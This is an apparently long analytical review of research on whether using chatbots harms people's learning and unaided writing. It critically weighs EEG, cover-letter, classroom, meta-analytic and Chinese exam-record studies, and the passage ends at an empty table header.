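The EEG comparison is also flawed because the groups had unequal practice at writing alone. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their alpha connectivity was higher than the no-tool group's in session 1 but lower than that group's in sessions 2 and 3. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that earlier reliance on ChatGPT had left the relevant brain networks less exercised. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia, whose criticism Information Age reports, reply that the no-tool group had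 three sessions to get used to writing alone, while the former ChatGPT users had only one. Comparing each group's first unaided essay removes that advantage, and the former ChatGPT users then show more connectivity. But they already knew the routine and the topic, so that comparison isn't fair either.

People who used ChatGPT for the first time in session 4 showed higher total connectivity than the original ChatGPT group had in any session. Kosmyna and colleagues infer that students may do better to work alone first and add AI later, but novelty could explain the result equally well, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding a group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, to show how much of the change comes from familiarity.

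### What "cognitive debt" means

Kosmyna and colleagues define **cognitive debt** as a condition in which repeated reliance on tools such as chatbots "replaces the effortful cognitive processes required for independent thinking". This saves the user effort now but later leads to less critical inquiry, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation. The metaphor comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced "debt" in 1992 to describe the trade-off of shipping immature code to save time, which slows development later.

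Other writers use the term differently. *PAUSE* applies it to the reduced brain activity itself, and some software researchers use it for a team's fading understanding of its own code. The difference matters because reduced activity during a task is effort saved, and there is a debt only if harm follows.

The experiment did not measure any of the three costs directly. Kosmyna and colleagues' main evidence for the debt is that former ChatGPT users kept to a narrow set of ideas and reused phrases from their assisted essays, a finding they call preliminary. One of their examples of a reused phrase is "before speaking", which a writer could easily have taken from the essay question, which asked whether we should "always think before we speak".

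### Effort during writing and lasting skill

Kosmyna and colleagues collected some evidence on the quality of unaided writing. Two English teachers marked the essays without knowing that there were different groups. They found some of the essays polished but "soulless", and gave them lower marks for content and originality than for language. Yet they gave high marks to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone in session 4. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract that the ChatGPT group did worse than the no-tool group on scoring as well as on the neural and linguistic measures. Many of the marks appear only in charts for single topics, and Stanković and colleagues note that some topic-level results rest on two to four essays per group.

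The former ChatGPT users' high marks don't prove that they kept their skill, because they had not written an unaided essay at the start for comparison and were returning to a familiar topic. Larger experiments have tested unaided writing more directly.

The study also involved very little chatbot use. The ChatGPT users had been writing essays for years, and they spent only an hour writing with it over four months, on three 20-minute essays. That was enough to show that people who let ChatGPT write for them remember less of the text and probably work less hard on it. The study can't show whether their writing would get worse after hundreds of such hours, which also depends on how much they still write themselves.

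## Do people write worse once the chatbot is taken away?

Two larger projects tested whether people write worse after using AI, which the brain-activity study could not do. Participants worked with or without AI, then wrote something new without it. In both projects, those who had used AI wrote at least as well afterwards as those who had not. But they had used it for only minutes, so the results are better evidence about whether people can learn from a chatbot than about whether years of use weaken their writing.

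### Three experiments on cover letters

Lira and colleagues ran three experiments in which adults from an online recruitment site rewrote cover letters. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most favorable result.

In Study 2, 2,238 people first spent two minutes improving a badly written letter. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use just enough formatting, and make it easy to respond. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on a second letter with an AI tool, practise on it on their own, or skip practice. The tool rewrote letters to fit the principles. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting. OpenAI's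 GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each principle.

During practice, the AI group's letters scored about 1 SD higher than those of people practising alone. On the unaided test, the AI group led by 0.38 SD (5.01 points against 4.53). The lead was 0.41 SD a day later, when 87% of participants returned to rewrite another letter. Yet the AI group had typed less during practice, spent slightly less time and reported less effort.

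Study 3 compared the tool with other kinds of help. All 2,997 participants first rewrote a letter alone. In a later session they revised it with the AI tool, with tips and examples they found through Google, or with help from one of 49 professional editors. The editors, who averaged 25 years of experience, sent back comments and a rewritten letter. Then everyone took the unaided test.

Study 4, with 2,003 people, repeated Study 2 but replaced the group that skipped practice with one that read the AI tool's rewrite of the practice letter and could not edit it.

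In all three studies, the researchers also showed other people pairs of letters written without help and asked which applicant they would rather interview. The table compares the group that practised with AI to each of the other groups.

| Study | Compared with | Lead of the AI group in GPT-4o's scores (d) | Pairings won (AI group / other group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practising alone | 0.38 | 54% / 50% |
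| 2 | No practice | 0.47 | 54% / 47% |
| 3 | Professional editors | 0.20 | 51% / 51% |
| 3 | Google Search | 0.46 | 51% / 47% |
| 4 | Practising alone | 0.34 | 51% / 47% |
| 4 | Reading an AI example | −0.03 (not significant) | 51% / 52% |

Study 4 best explains the gains. People who only read the example did as well as people who used the tool, despite spending over two minutes less, and the two groups still performed equally well a day later. Participants therefore seem to have learned from seeing a good rewrite of a letter they had just been reading, which a teacher could also give them on paper.

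### Reasons for caution about the cover letters

Study 2 compared the AI group with people who learned almost nothing from practising alone. They practised for about four minutes and received one AI-written suggestion for improving their letter, but did not score significantly better than people who skipped practice (d = 0.09). A student who writes an essay every week and gets a teacher's comments on it has more to lose by handing the writing to a chatbot.

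The AI group put in almost as much effort as people working alone. Its members practised for 3.7 minutes on average, compared with 4.2, and 95% of them edited the tool's output before submitting it. The results may therefore not apply to people who send a chatbot's letter unread.

The lesson, the tool and the scoring also used the same five principles, so a participant could gain points by imitating the tool's layout. In Study 2, the AI group's lead over people who practised alone was 1.10 points for formatting and 0.61 for ease of navigation, but only 0.18 to 0.28 for each of the other three principles. Formatting and navigation account for about 72% of the total lead. These two principles cover things like bold type, headings and the order of information, which a writer can pick up from a single example, while learning to build an argument probably takes longer.

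Human readers noticed less improvement than GPT-4o's scores indicated. In Study 2, they preferred the AI group's letter in 54% of pairings. If they had always chosen the letter with the higher score, that figure would have been about 62%, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In Study 3, readers liked the unaided letters equally whether the writers had worked with editors or with AI. The claim that AI taught people more than professional editors did therefore depends on GPT-4o's scores.

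On a sample of 100 letters, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of two human raters, whose ratings correlated at 0.74 with each other. One of the raters was the paper's first author. Lira and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude rescore the letters, in case GPT-4o favoured text like its own. They report that this did not weaken the effects, but in Study 2 it reduced the lead over people who practised alone from 0.38 SD to 0.28, which was still significant.

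Some participants may have had help on the unaided tests, because they took them on their own computers. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, also recruited through Prolific for a different writing experiment and told participants not to use outside AI. They excluded 7 of the 54 participants for appearing to have used it anyway. In the cover-letter experiments, 2.9% of participants admitted using outside help during the test, and leaving them out hardly changed the result. Undetected cheating would exaggerate the benefit of AI practice only if the AI group cheated more than the others.

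The task was also narrow, since participants rewrote somebody else's letter. Ruth, the writer at the housing charity, has to find the facts for a funding application and decide what to argue before layout matters. A ChatGPT example might teach her how a particular funder likes its applications to look, but the experiments did not test whether it would help her find the facts or decide what to argue.

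### Essays a week after using ChatGPT

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College, a US liberal-arts college, tested longer pieces of writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, which also contains the model of student effort described earlier. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI, while the rest could use only ordinary websites and a text that everyone received. Everyone then took a short knowledge test without help.

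About a week later, the students came back for a longer test and a second essay on the same topic, both without AI or notes. The researchers had not told them to expect either. Graders with postgraduate degrees marked the essays without knowing who had used AI. The results are averages of their marks and an AI model's. The table shows how far the students who had been allowed AI were ahead of the others.

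| | Knowledge test | Essay quality |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 0.28 SD (p = 0.02) | 0.34 SD (p = 0.02), with AI available |
| A week later, all unaided | 0.21 SD (p = 0.07) | 0.24 SD (p = 0.08) |

Neither result from the second week is statistically significant at the 5% level. For the unaided essays, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 SD to a gain of about 0.51 SD. This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it makes a large loss after one session unlikely.

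The essays also tested knowledge as well as writing skill, because a student who remembers more about CRISPR can write a better essay about it. The largest gain in the unaided essays was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), which fits with students knowing more about the topic. Style and clarity improved by 0.27 SD, and organization improved least (0.15 SD, not significant). The students did not write an unaided essay at the start, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was in their writing and how much in their knowledge.

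Some students used forbidden help on the first knowledge test. Those who had been allowed AI for the essay were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit it, and excluding everyone who did cuts the gain on that test from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Proctors saw no violations in the second session and no student admitted to any, so cheating is less likely to have affected the later results. But the gap in admitted cheating on the first test makes it more plausible that the AI group in the cover-letter experiments also cheated more.

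Contractor and Reyes held study time almost constant, with both groups using nearly all of the 35 minutes. The students with AI moved about 5% of their time from writing to reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task somewhat more. Outside a laboratory, a student who finishes an essay in 10 minutes may stop working. The researchers acknowledge this and do not conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

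Differences in effort may also explain why people in Melumad and Yun's experiments, described earlier, wrote weaker advice after learning from a chatbot's summary. The Middlebury students had a fixed amount of time to fill and could use a set text and any website alongside ChatGPT, so they were less likely to rely on the chatbot alone.

The students' later prose showed little sign of ChatGPT use. In the first session, an AI detector flagged 22 percentage points more text in the essays of students who were allowed AI than in the other group's. A week later, the groups did not differ significantly. The AI group's essays were no more alike than the other group's in either session, although earlier experiments on AI-assisted writing and brainstorming had found that AI makes people's ideas more similar.

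All these figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The July 2026 version, published by the labour-economics network IZA, gives different essay results for the same experiment. In the July version, students with AI wrote first essays that were only slightly better, and the significant gains a week later were in style and relevance to the question. In the October version, the first essays were clearly better, and the significant gains a week later were in style and use of evidence. The students wrote nothing new between the two versions, so the differences must come from revised grading and analysis. This is a reason to be cautious about the results for any single aspect of essay quality, although the gain in style appears in both versions.

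The closest evidence Contractor and Reyes cite on experienced writers is a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. In that study, using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers.

### Outsourcing and assisted learning

The students at Middlebury chose how to use ChatGPT. A research assistant read their conversations and sorted the students by whether they had the chatbot do the work (outsourcing, which the paper calls "automation"), used it for explanations and feedback (assisted learning, or "augmentation"), or did both. The table compares each group's essays with those of students who had no AI.

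| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay, with AI | Second essay, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing | 7 | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD |
| Assisted learning | 46 | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD |

Students who outsourced the first essay handed in excellent work but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later, as one would expect if ChatGPT wrote the first essay and they wrote the second. With only seven such students, this isn't good evidence that outsourcing harmed their writing. The 95% confidence interval for their unaided essays runs from about 1 SD below the students without AI to 0.7 SD above. None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically significant.

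The sorting was also uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in the outsourcing group instead of seven. Students who outsource an essay may also differ from the others in ways that affect their later work, such as how much they care about the topic.

Experiments that steer people at random towards one kind of use avoid this last problem. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, including the Turkish trial with its GPT Tutor, learners steered towards assisted learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, steering did not help. In one of these, written advice on using ChatGPT to learn led students at the University of Nottingham to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve. On balance, these results favour assisted learning, but all six experiments measured test scores, so they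 do not show whether it also protects writing.

### Interfaces that show writers what they have borrowed

If the way people use a chatbot matters, software might be able to influence it. Welzel and Vincent review decision-making experiments in which interfaces prompted users to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Users then accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they often found the interfaces harder to use and less satisfying. The tasks in such experiments usually have a right answer, so researchers can count how often people follow bad advice. Overreliance is harder to measure in writing, because a paragraph has no single right answer.

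Welzel and Vincent instead measured how closely people's writing resembled an AI's suggestion. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and did two writing tasks on it, at least one with an AI suggestion on screen. Two people writing about the same story will share some words, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment.

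The AI suggestion for the other task was only an outline. The complete answer always came with an analysis task and the outline with a creative one, so this doesn't show that outlines influence writers less than complete answers do.

The researchers then built a writing interface that shows users, as they type, how much of the AI's response appears in their text. They tried it with four students, who thought aloud while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. The display seemed to make the students more aware of what they were reusing. Four people are enough to check whether a design makes sense to users but too few to estimate an effect, and the students did not take an unaided writing test afterwards.

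It is also unclear whether writers should try to keep the overlap low. People in the cover-letter experiments seem to have learned by imitating a good example, which a warning about similarity might have discouraged. Welzel and Vincent themselves note that resembling a high-quality AI text may be beneficial. A better test of such an interface would give it to a random half of a large group of writers and compare the two halves' unaided writing some weeks later.

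### The average over 14 experiments

To put their own result in context, Contractor and Reyes combined the results of other experiments on AI and learning. Each experiment had to randomly assign at least 50 students, include a group without AI and end with an unaided test. As of October, 14 experiments met these criteria, with an average gain from AI of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

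They used a random-effects average, which allows AI's true effect to differ between experiments and estimates the mean of those effects. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about that mean, not the range in which the next experiment's result should fall. Individual results vary much more widely, as these examples show.

| Subject and place | Students | Kind of AI help | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
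|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Guided tutor in half of lessons | 0.26 |
| Maths, Turkey | 839 | Plain GPT-4 | −0.19 |
| | | GPT-4 giving hints | −0.01 |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | Chatbot practice | 0.24 |
| Esperanto, UK | 572 | Unrestricted ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT with advice on learning | −0.12 |
| Economics, Germany | 334 | Tutor available throughout | 0.34 |
| | | Tutor after 10 minutes of reading alone | 0.13 |
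| Dental skills, China | 187 | ChatGPT as well as videos | 0.67 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | AI with structured prompts | 0.86 |
| | | AI without guidance | 0.09 |

An average effect of 0.19 standard deviations would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The true effect may be smaller. The four largest experiments found effects between −0.19 and 0.26, and every effect above 0.5 came from an experiment with fewer than 200 students. Small experiments are more likely to give extreme results by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the encouraging ones.

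The results also don't fit a simple rule that restricting the chatbot protects learning. Students in Turkey did better with hints than with answers, and structured prompts helped the engineering students. But the economics students in Berlin gained more from a tutor they could consult from the start than from one that appeared only after they had read alone for 10 minutes. That counts slightly against the advice to work alone first and add AI later, which Kosmyna and colleagues drew from their switch session.

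None of the 14 experiments tested essay writing. The closest were language lessons in English and Esperanto. The average therefore provides some evidence that students can still learn when they have access to AI, but very little about how that access affects their writing.

### The retraction of a much larger estimate

A far more favourable figure circulated for almost a year. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 51 earlier studies in a Springer Nature journal. They concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance, with a Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples) of 0.867. An effect of that size would put the average student with ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of students without it.

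The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the retraction notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", and Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's inquiries. By then the paper had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers.

Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway had asked for the retraction within months of publication. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they report many errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* describes some of these: the meta-analysis gave conflicting numbers of included studies, failed to weight them properly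 and included one that had been retracted. Its chart of the individual results implied an average of about 0.5, well below the published 0.867.

Even a correct average of those studies would probably have been too high, because impressive findings are more likely to be published. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* estimates the effects without this bias. They shrink greatly, and the evidence for a benefit disappears. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so this is a reason to doubt the large effect, but it doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

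In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and behind a similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had reported an average effect of 0.70. They found flaws in the studies themselves that better arithmetic could not have fixed. In many of them, the students with ChatGPT had also been taught differently from the comparison group, and reports often left out details needed to tell whether the groups were comparable. If one class gets ChatGPT and group projects while another gets lectures, a difference in their marks can't be credited to ChatGPT.

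Lawson and colleagues also argue that assessments students took with access to ChatGPT should not count as evidence of learning. Contractor and Reyes excluded such assessments and required random assignment, which probably explains much of the gap between their average of 0.19 and the earlier 0.867. Computing quotes Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, as doubting that enough rigorous studies could exist so soon after ChatGPT's release. Wang and Fan included 51 studies published by February 2025, but more than a year and a half later, Contractor and Reyes listed only 14 that met their criteria.

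## What happens to students who use chatbots for months or years?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and the researchers largely decided how long people worked. A student at home can finish early and stop, week after week. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, reports that a Stanford review found credible causal evidence in only about 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education. Riley adds that researchers have mostly run laboratory studies or small evaluations because they can rarely link what children do at home to their marks.

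### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses records that make this link for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18, in a county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau provided 30 months of marks from monthly unaided, closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. Students did their weekly homework on a digital platform, which recorded when they opened and handed in each assignment.

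In June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. The share who had used it rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80%. Students chose their own tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and received no instructions on how to use them.

Students chose for themselves whether to use AI, and exams may become harder over time. **Difference-in-differences** addresses both problems by comparing the change in users' marks with the change in non-users' marks. Here is an example with invented scores:

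| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who start using a chatbot | 102 | 85 | −17 |
| Students who never use one | 98 | 93 | −5 |

The estimated effect is −17 − (−5) = −12 points. The five-point fall among non-users represents the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a harder exam. The four-point gap at the start doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares only changes. But the method assumes that without chatbots both groups would have changed by the same amount, which researchers call **parallel trends**. If something else had affected only the chatbot users at the same time, the estimate would wrongly include its effect.

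Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for each starting month, then averaged the results. For students who started in March 2024, for example, the "before" month was February 2024.

### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after they started using AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on monthly exams than they would have without it, according to these estimates. Their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Both percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not started using AI.

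The exam losses grew for about six months and then levelled off. The loss was 23% on county-wide exams, which students at different schools sat at the same time, so the result is unlikely to come from teachers adjusting their own tests.

The losses differed between subjects. Strömberg and colleagues report the maths loss in standard deviations. The other figures in this table are each subject's loss divided by the spread of scores in that subject.

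| Subject | Exam loss | Loss in SDs of that subject | Students who used AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% | about 0.9 | 30–40% |
| Maths | 22% | 0.84 | 66% |
| English | 17% | about 0.7 | 55% |
| Chinese | 9% | about 0.4 | 30–40% |

Students in grade 9 also took the high-school entrance exam, the Zhongkao, and those in grade 12 took the college entrance exam, the Gaokao. In June 2025, the average AI user scored about 7% lower on each exam than the researchers would have expected without AI. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored, on average, 24% lower than expected on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao.

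Riley presents these larger figures as the fall in "overall student performance", but they apply only to the earliest users, and few students used AI in 2023. Each student sat the 2025 exam only once, so the finding that losses take two years to reach full size comes from comparing early starters with late starters, who may differ in other ways.

If the slow build-up is real, it suggests missed learning more than skill loss. Monthly exams cover recent lessons, while entrance exams cover several years of work. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the entrance-exam material without it. If AI use had quickly eroded what students already knew, those who had recently started using it should have done much worse on the entrance exams too.

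### Students who kept up their homework time

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students asked the chatbots, so they inferred from how fast students worked whether they were outsourcing their assignments. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished in under 50 minutes, and half finished in under 45. These fast workers got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams.

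AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes had about the same exam scores as non-users who took equally long. They had been average students before they started, so greater ability alone doesn't explain their results. They also got higher homework marks than the non-users, which suggests they used AI for the work.

AI users who spent 55 minutes on homework did as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, but they may still have lost something. Non-users took 64 minutes on average, and those who took longer did better in exams, so these AI users only matched some of the quicker and weaker non-users. Strömberg and colleagues also warn against assuming that longer homework would restore faster AI users' marks, since the slower users may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot.

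Losses rose with reported use, from 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. This pattern could arise because AI harmed students' learning or because students turned to AI more as they fell behind.

Teachers could no longer rely on homework marks to spot students who were struggling. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worse in exams. Teachers also usually see a student's marks in only one subject, where a 20% fall isn't rare enough to cause alarm. It happened in about 4% of the monthly records of students who weren't using AI.

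### Did the chatbots cause the fall?

There is good evidence that users and non-users were similar at first. Before the users started using chatbots, the two groups' exam scores followed the same trend, and their average scores differed by only about 0.2%. The groups were also similar in family income, parents' jobs and other characteristics. In the grade that took the Gaokao in 2025, future users and non-users had almost identical Zhongkao scores in 2022, before the chatbots spread.

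A student's circumstances can still change in the month they start using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere. Their child may turn to a chatbot for help and also do worse at school because the parents are away. A first smartphone could also lead to both chatbot use and worse schoolwork, since it brings games and videos along with the chatbot.

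Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such shocks were common, they should also have hit students who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone was using it. But only five students in the sample had a comparable fall without AI. This is a strong argument against shocks explaining the whole loss, though smaller shocks could still explain part of it. Demombynes thinks the true effect may be "somewhat smaller" than the estimate.

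The starting dates are a more serious problem. Students reported them from memory in 2025, and although teachers told them to check when they had registered with each tool, nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would only make the effect seem to build up more slowly. But this argument holds only if the errors were unrelated to marks. A student who remembers that school started going badly in spring 2024 might also date their first use of AI to that spring.

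Some of the earliest dates are hard to believe. In early 2023, the estimated exam loss five months after starting was about 25%, so these students reported starting in autumn 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. China banned it, so students needed a VPN to reach it, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. It is unclear what software these students could have used to outsource so much homework.

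By June 2025, the loss five months after students started using chatbots was 16%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers had adapted. The later figure is also easier to trust, because capable chatbots were free in China by then. The two-year entrance-exam losses are harder to trust for the same reason, since they depend on students who said they had started by June 2023.

Students who had ever used AI scored about 5% lower on the 2025 Gaokao than those who never had, a gap of roughly 0.35 SD. This is probably the safest estimate in the study, because it doesn't depend on when students started using AI and the two groups had done equally well in 2022. It combines recent and long-term users, so it may understate the effect of heavy use.

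### Why the losses look so large

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, which Demombynes calls "extraordinarily large by the standards of education research". The way Strömberg and colleagues combined the marks makes it look larger. They averaged each student's scores across all subjects. A student who does badly in physics one month may do well in history, and averaging cancels some of these ups and downs. Students' averages therefore lie closer together than their marks in any one subject. The SD of the averages was 14.7 points, compared with about 29 for a typical subject:

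20 / 14.7 ≈ 1.4 SD of the averages

20 / 29 ≈ 0.7 SD of a single subject

The students lost the same 20 points in both calculations. Most experiments on AI and learning test a single subject, so 0.7 is the fairer figure to compare with their results.

These two SDs also raise a question about the data, because they imply a correlation between subjects of only about 0.15, whereas students who are good at one school subject are usually much more likely to be good at others. Averaging scores in eight subjects would reduce an SD of 29 to about 10 if the scores were unrelated, and would leave it at 29 if every student did equally well in all eight. The actual figure is 14.7. Uneven difficulty from one monthly exam to the next might account for some of the low correlation, but other researchers should check the data.

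Strömberg and colleagues defend the size of their Chinese result by noting that their 22% loss in maths is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial. The similar percentages aren't good evidence that the Chinese estimate is right, because the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD, while the Chinese loss was 0.84 SD. Months of outsourcing could well do more harm than the Turkish trial's few practice sessions.

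The loss is also large compared with the time that students saved. They had been studying for 42 to 44 hours a week, including 35 hours in class, and faster homework saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5 to 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest several ways this could lead to a 20% fall in exam scores. Homework is a form of practice testing, so an hour of it may matter more than an hour of other study. Students who outsource weekend homework probably also outsource weekday tasks, which the platform's times don't cover. Students who haven't practised last week's material may also follow less of this week's lesson. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure weekday outsourcing or learning in class.

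The study gives good reason to think that students who use chatbots to get through homework learn less, but it is a much less reliable guide to the size of the effect.

### Time on maths problems in the United States

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They couldn't tell who was using AI, so they applied difference-in-differences to two types of problem instead of to groups of students. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. This is harder with a graph problem, which requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

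One study analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. For high school students it fell by 31%, while ten-year-olds showed no detectable change.

To check whether people had simply become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues used a related test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 12% among students who took the test alone at home but did not change among those who took it under supervision.

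The odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If 70% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce this to about 64%, and an 85% rise would increase it to about 81%.

The result on learning is based on 6,698 supervised answers, far less data than the result on time, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in odds runs from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues used only questions that the software had assigned at random, which reduced the sample but kept the software's choice of questions from distorting the comparison.

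They argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern. But the rise at home and the fall under supervision could have separate causes. Students who consult a chatbot during a test at home will get more answers right, whatever they learned beforehand. The fall could come partly from weaker reading among students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted, which would make word problems harder but affect graph problems less.

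Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the practice records and test results come from different groups of students. They therefore can't show that the students who hurried through practice were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Neither of these studies randomized who used AI. Barcaui did in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, which gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a 10-minute presentation. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, except to copy its text word for word. The other half could use books, articles and ordinary web searches, but no AI.

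About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students back without telling them why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, while the others got 68.5%. The gap is about two questions, or 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

The ChatGPT users had spent an average of 3.2 hours on the task, while the others had spent 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in results shrank by about 40% but remained significant. Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT also made each hour less useful. That may be right, but students reported their own hours, and those who chose to study longer may also have been more interested in the subject, so adjusting for time can't cleanly separate these influences.

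The difference in hours may help explain why this trial and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had different results. In that experiment, American students worked for a fixed period, and those allowed to use AI knew somewhat more a week later. In Brazil, students could stop when they had enough for a presentation. Together with the Chinese and ALEKS data, the trial supports the claim that many students who have a chatbot practise less when they can choose how long to work. This step in the argument had been an assumption because short experiments did not test it.

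Barcaui's trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the students who left one group may have differed from those who left the other. Nobody checked whether the group without AI had followed the rules, although secret use of ChatGPT would probably have made the gap between the groups smaller.

It is also unclear how much of the tested material each student had studied. Barcaui writes that each student received one topic, but also that everyone studied the same set of topics. The test covered the whole set, so if students prepared only their own topic, many questions were about material they had at most heard about in a classmate's presentation.

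Barcaui also suggests that the ChatGPT users forgot more quickly. The trial can't show this, because students took no test right after their presentations. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at an assumed 100%. The ChatGPT users may instead have learned less to begin with.

### Exam essays as a measure of writing

These studies mostly measured knowledge of school and university subjects. None reports a separate mark for unaided writing. The Chinese county's language exams come closest, since they include composition. In the Gaokao's national papers, the essay is normally worth 60 of the 150 marks for Chinese, and writing tasks are worth about a quarter of the marks for English. Much of the rest tests reading and knowledge of the language.

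Strömberg and colleagues report only the total for each subject, so we can't tell how much of the 9% loss in Chinese came from the essay. Suppose the county's exams also gave the essay 40% of the marks, and students earned a similar share of the available marks on the essay and on the rest of the exam. Essay marks would have fallen by more than a fifth if the whole loss came from the essay, while marks for everything else would have fallen by 15% if none of it did.

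The loss in Chinese may also be small because fewer students used AI for it. At most 40% of all students did, or half of those who used AI at all. If only those students did worse, their average loss in Chinese was at least 18%, about the same as the average loss in English.

More detailed marks probably exist. In the provincial entrance exams, two examiners independently score each essay without knowing who wrote it. Researchers could use those scores to compare the unaided writing of students who had used chatbots for two years with that of students who had never used them.

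## Does a change in people's prose show a change in their skill?

Supervised essays are hard to obtain, so most researchers who study changes in writing have used coursework and application essays, which people write at home. These texts have changed a great deal since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But a chatbot may have written part of them, so they are poor evidence of how well people write alone.

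### How coursework and application essays changed

*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) analysed short essays from a free University of Helsinki online course on the ethics of AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications to an American master's programme in public policy. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied data-analysis reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (Mak and Walasek, 2025) compared ten years of reports by British psychology students.

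| Texts | Number and period | Main changes after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
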